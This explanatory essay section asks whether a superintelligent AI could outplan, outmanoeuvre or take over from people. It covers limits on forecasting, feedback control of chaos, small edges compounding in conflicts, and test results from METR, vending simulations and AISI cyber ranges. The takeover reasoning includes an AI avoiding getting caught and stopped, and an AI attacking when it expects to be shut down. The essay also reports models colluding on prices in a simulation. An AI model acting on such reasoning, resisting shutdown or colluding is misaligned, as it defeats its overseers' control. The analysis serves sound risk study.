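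Long horizons also leave fewer chances for a small advantage to add up. A player who wins 60% of games will almost always win a best-of-101 match, but will win a best-of-five match only 68% of the time. A chief executive may make only five major decisions in a career. An AI that ran many companies at once could make more, but it would still have to wait years for the results.

Heninger, in his reply for AI Impacts, accepts part of this argument but corrects Barak and Edelman's claim that the best possible long-term performance requires less skill because simple rules of thumb do as well as anything else. He answers that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them can be very difficult. In a chaotic system, he argues, each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit, but the skill needed to do as well as possible does not fall. He adds that the number of years matters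 less than how chaotic or complex the system is. For example, an eclipse a century away is easier to predict than next month's share prices.

### The opponent is people with AI

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI could take control only if two hypotheses hold. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so that anyone who used only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. They accept the first for the sake of argument but dispute the second, which matters because the AI would have to overpower future people who will have their own AI systems for programming, analysis and security.

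Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. Since both have AI engineers, the second firm's only advantage is its AI chief executive, and they expect that advantage to be small. They conclude that an AI engineer is worth much more than an AI chief executive.

Barak and Edelman distinguish two ways AI could help with strategy. An AI adviser recommends a decision and explains what it should achieve, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People can then check whether market share grows. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the company keeps to it for years, much as a chess program might give up its queen because of an enormous tree of later moves. They see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they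 doubt that company boards would trust them blindly.

One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so the essay would have to show that every such strategy fails. This puts too much of the burden of proof on the essay, because the AI must also recognise the winning strategy in advance or be able to try many. Suppose each strategy has a 2% chance of working. If failures have no consequences, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one succeeding. But if one failure in five gets the AI caught and stopped for good, its chance of ever succeeding is only about 9%. How much the objection matters therefore depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

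### What Swedish test scores show about leaders

Barak and Edelman cite evidence from Sweden, where the army tested the cognitive ability of nearly all young men. They take average scores by occupation from a study by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
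| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The heads of large firms scored lower than the doctors but earned about three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that cognitive ability matters less in jobs with longer horizons. They write that if this ability were the key to leading a company or country, we would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

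The army's test could not have shown such a result. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer explain in *Are CEOs born leaders?* that the test gives its highest score, 9, to everyone in roughly the top 4%. Even if every chief executive were a genius, their average score would be 9, which is two standard deviations above the mean on the conversion in the table.

Employers also choose leaders for traits other than intelligence. If boards valued ten unrelated traits equally and chose the top 0.1% of people by their total, the average person chosen would be only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in any one trait. A score of 0.85 is therefore compatible with intelligence being useful to leaders, as long as many other traits are useful too. Heninger makes a similar point about charisma.

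Adams and colleagues found some support for this explanation in a study of 1.3 million Swedish men, including 26,000 who ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. The psychologist's rating was the best predictor of who became a chief executive. About 17% of the heads of large companies were in the top 4% for cognitive ability, so men that able were roughly four times as common among them as in the population.

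The three traits together had a nearly straight-line relationship with chief executives' pay and the size of their firms. The line should flatten at the top if ability stopped helping within this range. But the relationship was weak, and the traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large firms receive. For each of these leaders, more than 100 other managers had a better combination of the traits. The study concludes that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

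Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians were, on average, clearly more able than the people they represented, even after allowing for family background. They called the system an "inclusive meritocracy". They examined who enters politics and did not test whether cleverer politicians plan better.

Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay their leaders so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if cleverness helped. But they also say that people disagree about how good even famous chief executives were, and that Steve Jobs did much better at Apple than at his other computer company, NeXT. If boards can't reliably tell a good strategist from a lucky one, their hiring choices are weak evidence of how much intelligence helps.

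It is also unclear whether leaders have longer horizons than doctors and engineers. Another reader of the essay pointed out that a good software engineer plans a program's structure long before it is finished, while many companies think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. The reader also mentioned the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before anyone knew whether the approach would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof.

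Finally, the comparison covers a narrow range of intelligence. The gap between doctors and the heads of large firms is about a third of a standard deviation, and every group in the table is human. Even a perfect measurement of what intelligence adds within that range would be weak evidence about an AI far outside it.

### Learning from rewards that come years later

Barak and Edelman's argument also concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns from the rewards that follow. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, and every step risks an error that ruins the whole attempt, the system will rarely receive a reward to learn from.

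If each of *H* steps carries a chance *p* of a ruinous error, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *p*)ᴴ. With a 1% risk per step, a system completes a 100-step task 37% of the time but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman point out that AlphaZero could practise easily because it could return to an earlier position and try another move. A company that enters the wrong market can't go back and start again.

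The same formula gives a reason for optimism about longer tasks. The system succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/*p* steps, so halving the error rate *p* doubles that length. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the system would finish the 1,000-step task 37% of the time. Improving reliability therefore helps much more here than improving precision does in a chaotic system, where measuring ten times more accurately only adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast. Developers can also reward progress along the way, and the system can notice and correct many of its errors.

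Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful AI mostly on short-term objectives, and they argue that such training need not produce long-term goals. An AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could deliberately write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to collect easy rewards later. They think it would not do this, because its training rewarded each task separately rather than the total. They concede in a footnote that a system trained this way could still acquire long-term goals by accident.

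This part of the argument is mainly about what an AI will want, and less about how well it could plan. It also depends on what developers choose to reward. A developer who wants to sell an AI that runs a business for a year has an obvious reason to train it on the year's profit, at least in simulation.

### From minutes to days of work

Since 2022, AI systems have become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. GPT-4, released in March 2023, succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 minutes. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the figure was 214 minutes, though METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond 16 hours.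 If a model's risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, the rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours means that this risk fell about 270-fold.

Sixteen hours is two working days, still far from years. But the length is doubling about every four months, according to recent estimates. Nobody knows whether that will continue, but if it did, seven more doublings would bring the length to about 2,000 hours, or a working year, in a little over two years.

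Even a 2,000-hour task would not necessarily involve long-term strategy. METR measures how much work a task takes, not how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. A software project can take months and still have tests that show immediately whether the program runs. Deciding whether to enter the Indian market might take one afternoon, but the result might be unclear for five years. METR's results show that AI is improving rapidly at what Barak and Edelman call short-term goals, as they predicted, but provide little evidence about decisions whose results take years to become clear.

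### AI systems that run small businesses

Experiments in which AI runs a business come somewhat closer. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, created a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the AI manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to slides published by AI Engineer (2026), an organiser of technical conferences, a run lasts about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed.

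How models compare with people depends on which human figure is used. In the first version of the game, according to IntuitionLabs, leading models made thousands of dollars on average, against a human baseline of $844. For the second version, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, and Epoch AI says that even the best models make a small fraction of this. The $63,000 figure does not come from a person playing the game.

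Andon Labs has also made the models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three of them ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for a strong human strategy, but the two figures are not directly comparable because competition can lower everyone's profits.

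Real shops have been harder for AI to run. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco for several weeks in an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of an ill-judged discount scheme and other mistakes. By August 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven AI-run vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, but that figure doesn't show whether they made a profit. Andon Labs has since put an AI in charge of a physical shop with human employees and a three-year lease, which should eventually be a better test of planning over years.

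These results are weak evidence for Barak and Edelman's claim, even though the AI did badly. The AI gave away too many discounts, and that mistake doesn't show that it had reached the limits of prediction. If a person really could earn $63,000, today's models earn far less than the simulation allows, and more capable ones may earn more. The experiments also test patience and attention more than strategy, because the AI sees its sales throughout the year and can change its prices when they fall.

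### When human judgement makes the answer worse

Barak and Edelman's conclusion also assumes that people will remain useful partners for their AI tools. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), tested this on 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models, 346 people with managerial experience and three investors with business school training read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most, before anyone knew the result.

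The researchers compared each predicted ranking with the final one, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. For pairs, guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
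| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than the model alone. The three correlations imply that the two rankings overlapped heavily, with a correlation of about 0.58 between them. By a rough calculation, the best possible mixture would have given the investor less than a tenth of the weight and improved on the model alone by less than 0.01.

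With only 30 projects, these differences are uncertain. The gap between the best model and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just short of the usual standard for significance. The three investors were recent business students, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with the world's best investors. The researchers also knew which model was best only afterwards, whereas a firm would have had to choose one in advance. It could have chosen badly by relying on other tests, where the Claude models did well, because they ranked near the bottom of the language models here. The managers also did better on a measure that matters more to an investor. Their five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites.

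The study is compatible with Barak and Edelman's view of long-term strategy, because it tested what they define as a short-term task, and they expect AI to do well on those. The projects finished within weeks, no rival reacted to the forecasts, and anyone could check the answers. Models that scored higher on a test of expert-level reasoning also tended to predict better, which suggests that more intelligence still helped on this task.

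It weakens the assumption that a person with AI advice will be at least as good as the AI, which holds only if the person knows when to defer. Barak and Edelman themselves give the example of chess, where teams of people and programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but the human partner has probably since become superfluous. Csaszar and colleagues combined finished rankings, so people who discuss each case with an AI might still do better than the AI alone. People may also contribute in ways that the study left out, such as choosing the goal or finding information that the AI lacks.

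If people do best by accepting the AI's advice on each short-term question, the human-led firm in the thought experiment may still keep up with the AI-led one. Its chief executive would then make fewer of the decisions, and the firm would depend more on its AI advisers being honest. Heninger doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. No experiment has compared the two kinds of firm over several years.

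How much extra intelligence would help with a long-term strategy depends on how long it takes to find out whether each major decision was right, how many such decisions the strategy involves, and how much better the AI is than people who have similar AI tools and know when to follow their advice. The most common mistake is to conclude that greater intelligence would not help a leader because today's leaders are not the most intelligent people.

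## Reaching a goal without a long forecast

Nobody can forecast the wind for a whole Atlantic crossing, but sailors still arrive because they check their position and correct their course many times on the way. An agent that can't predict far ahead can often act well in the same way. It can also keep to the predictable parts of the world, change a system to make it predictable, or choose plans that work in many futures.

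### Correcting errors as they appear

Feedback control steers a system by repeatedly measuring and correcting its state, instead of predicting its whole path. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting when somebody will open a window.

This changes the information an agent needs. In the simplified pinball game described earlier, errors in the ball's position grow about fivefold with every bounce. To forecast 12 bounces, the player must start with an error 5¹² times smaller than the error they can tolerate at the end. Each bit of information halves the uncertainty, so the player needs about 28 extra bits before the first bounce.

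Suppose the player could measure the ball after every bounce and push it back towards the intended path. A ball that starts within 1 cm of the path will be within 5 cm of it after one bounce. If a measurement shows which fifth of that range the ball is in, the player can push it back to within 1 cm. Identifying the correct fifth takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information.

| Bounces | Extra bits needed at the start to forecast them all | Bits per bounce needed to hold the error steady |
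|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 28 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 232 | 2.3 |

Over 12 bounces, both methods use about 28 bits in total. But the forecaster has to get them all from one measurement accurate to about the width of an atom, while the controller only has to locate the ball to within a centimetre each time and can continue indefinitely. Real pinball machines don't give players this much control between the disks, so the calculation only shows how much information control requires.

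### The data-rate theorem

The figure of 2.3 bits is an example of a general result called the data-rate theorem. Let *xₙ* be the error at step *n*. Each step multiplies the error by *a* (which is greater than 1), a random disturbance *Zₙ* adds to it, and the controller subtracts a correction *Uₙ*:

*xₙ*₊₁ = *axₙ* + *Zₙ* − *Uₙ*

If errors grow by a factor of *a* each step, a controller that receives fewer than log₂ *a* bits per step cannot keep them within bounds, however intelligent it is. Any rate above log₂ *a* is enough. If several quantities describe the system, the minimum is the sum of log₂ |*λ*| over the unstable eigenvalues *λ*, whose magnitudes are the factors by which errors grow in different directions.

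Kawan and Yüksel (2019) review the theorem's history in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved one of the general versions for systems without noise. Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved a version for noisy systems, where the aim is to limit the average squared error.

In practice, a controller may receive only one of a fixed number of possible messages at each step. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that if errors grow by a factor of *a* per step, the smallest number of messages that can keep the system stable is *a* rounded down, plus one. Fivefold growth therefore requires six messages, because with only five the disturbances would accumulate. If each disturbance is at most 1 mm, a simple scheme with six messages eventually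 keeps the error within 6 mm. Ten messages would keep it within 2 mm, and no number could guarantee less than 1 mm. Better measurement has steeply diminishing returns here too, but even the minimum number of messages keeps the system under control for as long as the controller runs.

The theorem assumes that errors grow at the same rate everywhere, that the controller knows how the system responds, and that it can make corrections as large as necessary. Kostina and colleagues extend their result to fixed delays and to channels that lose a small fraction of messages. Kawan and Yüksel explain that when the growth rate of errors varies from place to place, the standard approximations work well for holding a system near one point but hardly at all for controlling it everywhere.

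Feedback replaces one long forecast with many short ones, each of which still has to be roughly right until the next measurement. If the pinball player could measure only every third bounce, errors would grow 125-fold between measurements, and each measurement would have to supply about seven bits of information.

### Controlling chaos with small pushes

Chaos can make a system easier to steer. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed adjustments can turn chaotic motion into a regular cycle. A chaotic system repeatedly comes close to cycles that it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it, but it soon drifts away because these cycles are unstable. The controller waits until the system approaches the chosen cycle, then makes a small adjustment each time round to keep it there. It can calculate these adjustments from past measurements, without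 the system's equations.

A standard example is the logistic map, which calculates each value of *x* from the one before:

*xₙ*₊₁ = *μxₙ*(1 − *xₙ*)

When *μ* is 3.9, *x* varies chaotically between 0 and 1. If *x* were exactly 2.9/3.9, or about 0.744, it would stay there, but a small error grows 1.9-fold at each step. The controller can cancel an error of 0.001 by changing *μ* by only about 0.01 for one step. If it can't change *μ* by more than that, it has to wait until *x* lands within 0.001 of the target. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017), which applies the method to this map, notes that the wait gets longer as the permitted changes get smaller.

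In the computer model of a dripping tap in *Controlling a leaky tap*, the control took about 150 drops to make the drips regular. When the researchers switched the control off 2,000 drops after starting it, the dripping immediately became chaotic again.

The method also works on real physical systems. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists successful experiments with a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed how to shorten the wait by using the system's sensitivity to steer it to a chosen state, even with some noise. If the effect of a push doubles at every step, it grows about a billionfold in 30 steps, so a tiny push at the right time can be enough.

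Small pushes can only select from what the system might have done anyway, and noise can occasionally knock it far from the chosen cycle. According to *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos*, the original method is also hard to apply to very fast systems, because a computer has to analyse each cycle before acting. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) gains time by calculating each adjustment one or more cycles in advance. This allows control at higher speeds but requires a slightly longer forecast.

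### Keeping to the predictable parts

According to Heninger, professional pinball players try to keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. They typically catch it with the flippers, then aim it carefully at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers.

Suppose a shot at the ramp brings the ball back safely 95% of the time, and a shot at the disks does so 70% of the time. A player who always chooses the ramp averages 20 shots per ball, while one who always chooses the disks averages about three. If practice raises the ramp player's success rate to 99%, the average rises to 100 shots. Skill can therefore make a large difference in pinball even though nobody can predict more than about 12 bounces off the disks.

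Heninger finds the resulting game rather boring. He guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls after a few uses to bring the chaos back.

In human affairs, this strategy works only if the predictable parts are enough to reach the goal. A bank can make a good profit by lending only to people with long records of repaying their debts. A political party can concentrate on its safe seats, but if they don't add up to a majority, it has to compete in the uncertain ones.

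### Making a system predictable

A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but shaking its pivot up and down quickly enough can hold it upright. For a single pendulum of length *L*, the pivot's highest speed has to exceed √(2*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This is about 2 metres per second for a pendulum 20 cm long. A pivot moving 1 cm either side of its centre reaches that speed at about 32 vibrations per second. Unlike someone balancing a broom on their hand, the machine shaking the pivot doesn't have to measure which way the pendulum is falling.

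People often change their circumstances so that they have less to predict. A farmer who installs irrigation depends less on knowing when it will rain, and an airline that agrees a fixed price for fuel depends less on forecasting the price of oil.

These changes require access to the system and enough power or money to alter it. An agent that already has a lot of influence can therefore make its surroundings much more predictable than a weak one can. This does more to explain how a powerful AI might keep control of something than how an AI with few resources would become powerful.

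### Plans for many futures

An agent can also choose a plan that works reasonably well whatever happens. Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop before a summer that is equally likely to be wet or dry. The table shows each crop's profit in thousands of pounds.

| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Millet | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| Hardy maize | 80 | 80 | 80 |

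A farmer with a perfect forecast would plant rice before wet summers and millet before dry ones, and would earn 95 on average. If only rice and millet were available, the farmer would earn 55 without the forecast, so the forecast would be worth 40. With hardy maize also available, the farmer could earn 80 without the forecast, which would then be worth only 15. A planner clever enough to find or breed such a crop can use intelligence to make up for most of the missing forecast.

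An agent that can't predict which plan will work can try several at once if it has enough resources. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. If ten projects each have an independent 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds.

The benefit is much smaller if the projects can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a problem that ruins all ten, and otherwise each has a 40% chance of success. Each project still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 50%. Copies of one AI may be especially prone to shared failures because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

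### The debate over plans that avoid prediction

Readers made a version of this reply when Heninger and Johnson's essay appeared on an online forum as *The Power of Intelligence*. One critic saw nothing in the essay that would usefully limit a superintelligence. The critic wrote that people deal with weather partly by forecasting it, but also by finding ways to handle whatever weather comes. In this view, intelligence is about making the outcomes one wants more likely, and prediction is only one means.

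Heninger took this to mean that the limits matter more for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, than for other kinds of AI. Another critic thought that even an oracle could avoid the limits, because its users could ask for plans that solve their problems, and a capable oracle would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

The critics are right that a limit on forecasting does not necessarily limit what can be achieved. But they assume that the goal can be reached by a plan without unpredictable steps, and this has to be shown for each goal.

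Two other commenters disagreed about whether control can go further than prediction. One argued that a chaotic system is highly steerable because a very weak influence can have large effects later. The other replied that no agent can control a system further than it can predict it. The data-rate theorem largely settles this. A controller has to predict the effects of its corrections until the next measurement, but it can keep control far beyond its prediction horizon if it keeps measuring and correcting. A third participant pointed out that control ends when the controller loses contact with the system, as happened with the dripping tap.

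### When control fails in human affairs

Feedback requires frequent observation, but many social results become visible slowly. Governments usually publish economic growth figures every three months and often revise them later. If errors in managing an economy doubled every month, they would grow eightfold between reports.

The controller also has to act before the errors grow too large. An AI that trades shares can react in a fraction of a second, which gives it an advantage. But an AI can't make a parliament pass a law faster by thinking quickly, and a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices.

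Even a fast controller needs enough force. In the equation above, a controller whose largest correction is *U* cannot bring back an error greater than *U*/(*a* − 1) without a lucky disturbance. If the pinball player can push the ball by at most 4 cm per bounce and errors grow fivefold, the player cannot recover from an error of more than 1 cm. An error of only 0.1 mm will pass this limit after three missed corrections in a row. Similarly, a central bank may be able to stop a financial panic by lending to banks early, while a single investor could not stop it at any stage.

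The controller must also know what its actions will do. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) applies the method of Ott and colleagues to a mathematical model of business cycles. In this model, one simple chaotic equation drives other parts, and controlling that equation steadies them as well. No government has such a precise equation for a real economy, or a setting that it can adjust as freely as *μ*. People may also change their behaviour in response to a policy, and opponents will resist attempts to steer them.

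Finally, a goal that allows only one attempt may still allow feedback along the way. A rocket launches only once, but its computers correct its course throughout the flight. Control is much harder when the first action commits the agent to everything that follows, as in a surprise attack that fails if the target notices it early. An AI could practise in simulations beforehand, but these help only if they are accurate enough.

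An AI may be able to control a system that nobody can predict, and the most common mistake is to assume otherwise. Whether it could reach a goal without a long forecast depends on how much errors grow between observations, whether it can correct them before they become too large for it to fix, and whether it could recover from a failed attempt. If it can't use feedback, it needs a plan that avoids the unpredictable steps or works however they turn out.

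## Winning a conflict with a limited advantage in foresight

Unlike the wind a ship sails through, an opponent tries to stop you from reaching your goal. But the opponent has to act under much the same uncertainty, so the result of a conflict depends more on the gap between the two sides' foresight than on how well either side can foresee events.

Suppose two warships meet in fog so thick that nobody can see further than 300 metres. If one crew can see 300 metres and the other only 200, the first crew can fire first, even though the fog limits both. But the fog also caps the first crew's advantage. If the second crew could already see 290 metres, the first crew's better eyesight would help very little.

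A limit on foresight therefore gives two opponents roughly equal foresight only if the weaker one is already close to that limit. Even then, the stronger side may win because it acts faster, has more forces or makes better use of the same forecast.

### Unpredictable moves and a predictable winner

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of playing chess against the program Stockfish 17. They could easily predict that it would win, but they could not predict its moves, because that would require playing at least as well as Stockfish. They expect that as AI gets smarter, its actions in the real world will likewise become harder to predict, while it will become easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

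This may seem odd, since the moves decide who wins. They attribute it to the many consequences of the rules of chess that a weaker player hasn't worked out. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, the weaker one should suspect that it is good for a reason they have missed.

The chess engine Stockfish can't predict with certainty what its opponent will do. It searches for moves that leave it in a good position whatever the reply, so it can win without predicting those replies accurately.

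We can be confident in Stockfish because it has an enormous record of games, played under fixed rules by sides that start with equal forces. If it started without its queen, a grandmaster with plenty of time to think would be the favourite. The example shows that an agent can win reliably even when its individual moves are unpredictable, but not that an AI would have such an advantage in a war, where the sides are rarely equal and nobody has seen the AI fight before.

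### How small edges add up

Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each round of a contest, and whoever wins more rounds wins overall. That side's chance of winning the contest is 55% if there is one round and about 84% if there are 101 independent rounds.

| Chance of winning each round | 1 round | 11 rounds | 101 rounds | 1,001 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
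| 55% | 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With *n* rounds and a chance *p* of winning each, the better side's expected lead is *n*(2*p* − 1) rounds. The typical effect of luck on the lead grows only with the square root of *n*. For small edges, the lead divided by the effect of luck is therefore about

(2*p* − 1)√*n*

A side whose edge is one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many rounds to have the same chance of winning overall. With a 51% chance of winning each round, it would need about 2,500 rounds to reach the same 84% chance.

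The more skilled side is more likely to win a long series of battles than a single one, so the weaker side should prefer to settle everything at once. Suppose each side has ten ships, and the winner of each battle captures one of the loser's ships. A side with a 55% chance of winning each battle will end up with all 20 ships about 88% of the time. If both sides stake everything on one battle, the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 12% to 45%.

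The same calculation shows how a small force could defeat a large one. A side with five ships against 95 would win the war about 63% of the time if it won 55% of battles. But this requires every battle to be one ship against one, which an admiral with 95 ships would try hard to avoid.

The risk of a single decisive battle may also deter the stronger side from attacking. Suppose defeat would leave it with nothing, and it values peace 60% as much as victory. A 55% chance of victory is then worth less than peace, so it should wait. If it expects the peace to end soon, for example because people plan to shut it down, waiting is worth less and it may prefer to attack at the same odds.

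These figures assume the rounds are independent, but an opponent may learn from each defeat, and one false assumption can ruin a whole campaign. How well the calculation applies to an AI depends on whether it could gain power through many small contests, such as trades and negotiations, or would have to risk everything on one attack.

### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

Unlike chess, many conflicts involve luck, secrets and bargaining. AI systems have beaten skilled people at games with each of these features.

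In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm tested a program called Pluribus at six-player poker. It played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, and won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Pluribus couldn't foresee the cards, and it usually searched only a short way ahead rather than to the end of the hand.

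Brown and Sandholm note that even top professionals often lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck, so they used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from their results. By a rough calculation, if luck typically moves a player's winnings by about ten big blinds per hand, a player as good as Pluribus would be ahead only 52% of the time after 100 hands, 68% after 10,000, and almost 100% after a million.

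In Stratego, each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that their program DeepNash, which did not search ahead, had won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert players on an online platform. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Samuel Sokota and colleagues (2025) judged that earlier programs had fallen short of the best human players, and reported that their own program, trained for only a few thousand dollars, was far better than any human. People had evidently been playing well below the best possible level in a game that hides most of the important information from both sides.

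The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players command the powers of Europe before the First World War and make and break alliances in private conversations. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Later work instead attributed Cicero's success mainly to its choice of moves. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was poor at deception and persuasion. The experiments with debaters suggest that newer language models are much better at persuading people, so this weakness may not last.

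These games, like chess and Hex, are far easier to practise than a war, but the results are still good evidence that luck and hidden information do not cancel out the advantage of skill.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Computer security is closer to real conflict, but the main public tests of AI attackers have left out human defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

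In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

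With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. If the improvement is real, the model may have become only slightly more reliable at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 96.3% success rate per step would produce 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 98.4% would produce 6.

The results on a harder network, Zero Energy, are much less likely to be due to luck. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median cost of a successful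 run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a test that had taken five months to design, build and secure.

The conditions helped the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, by mistake, gave both Astra models more access at the start than it intended, though it gave them no login details. There was no human defence team, and in The Last Ones setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI still regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum, because the models behaved in new ways that suggest further abilities.

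In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The tests show that greater skill helps against a network's fixed defences, but they don't show how much it would help against people who are watching and responding.

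So far, AI has mainly made real cyberattacks faster. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and their tools did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't do, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

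### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

If speed and numbers can win conflicts, an AI might not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed.

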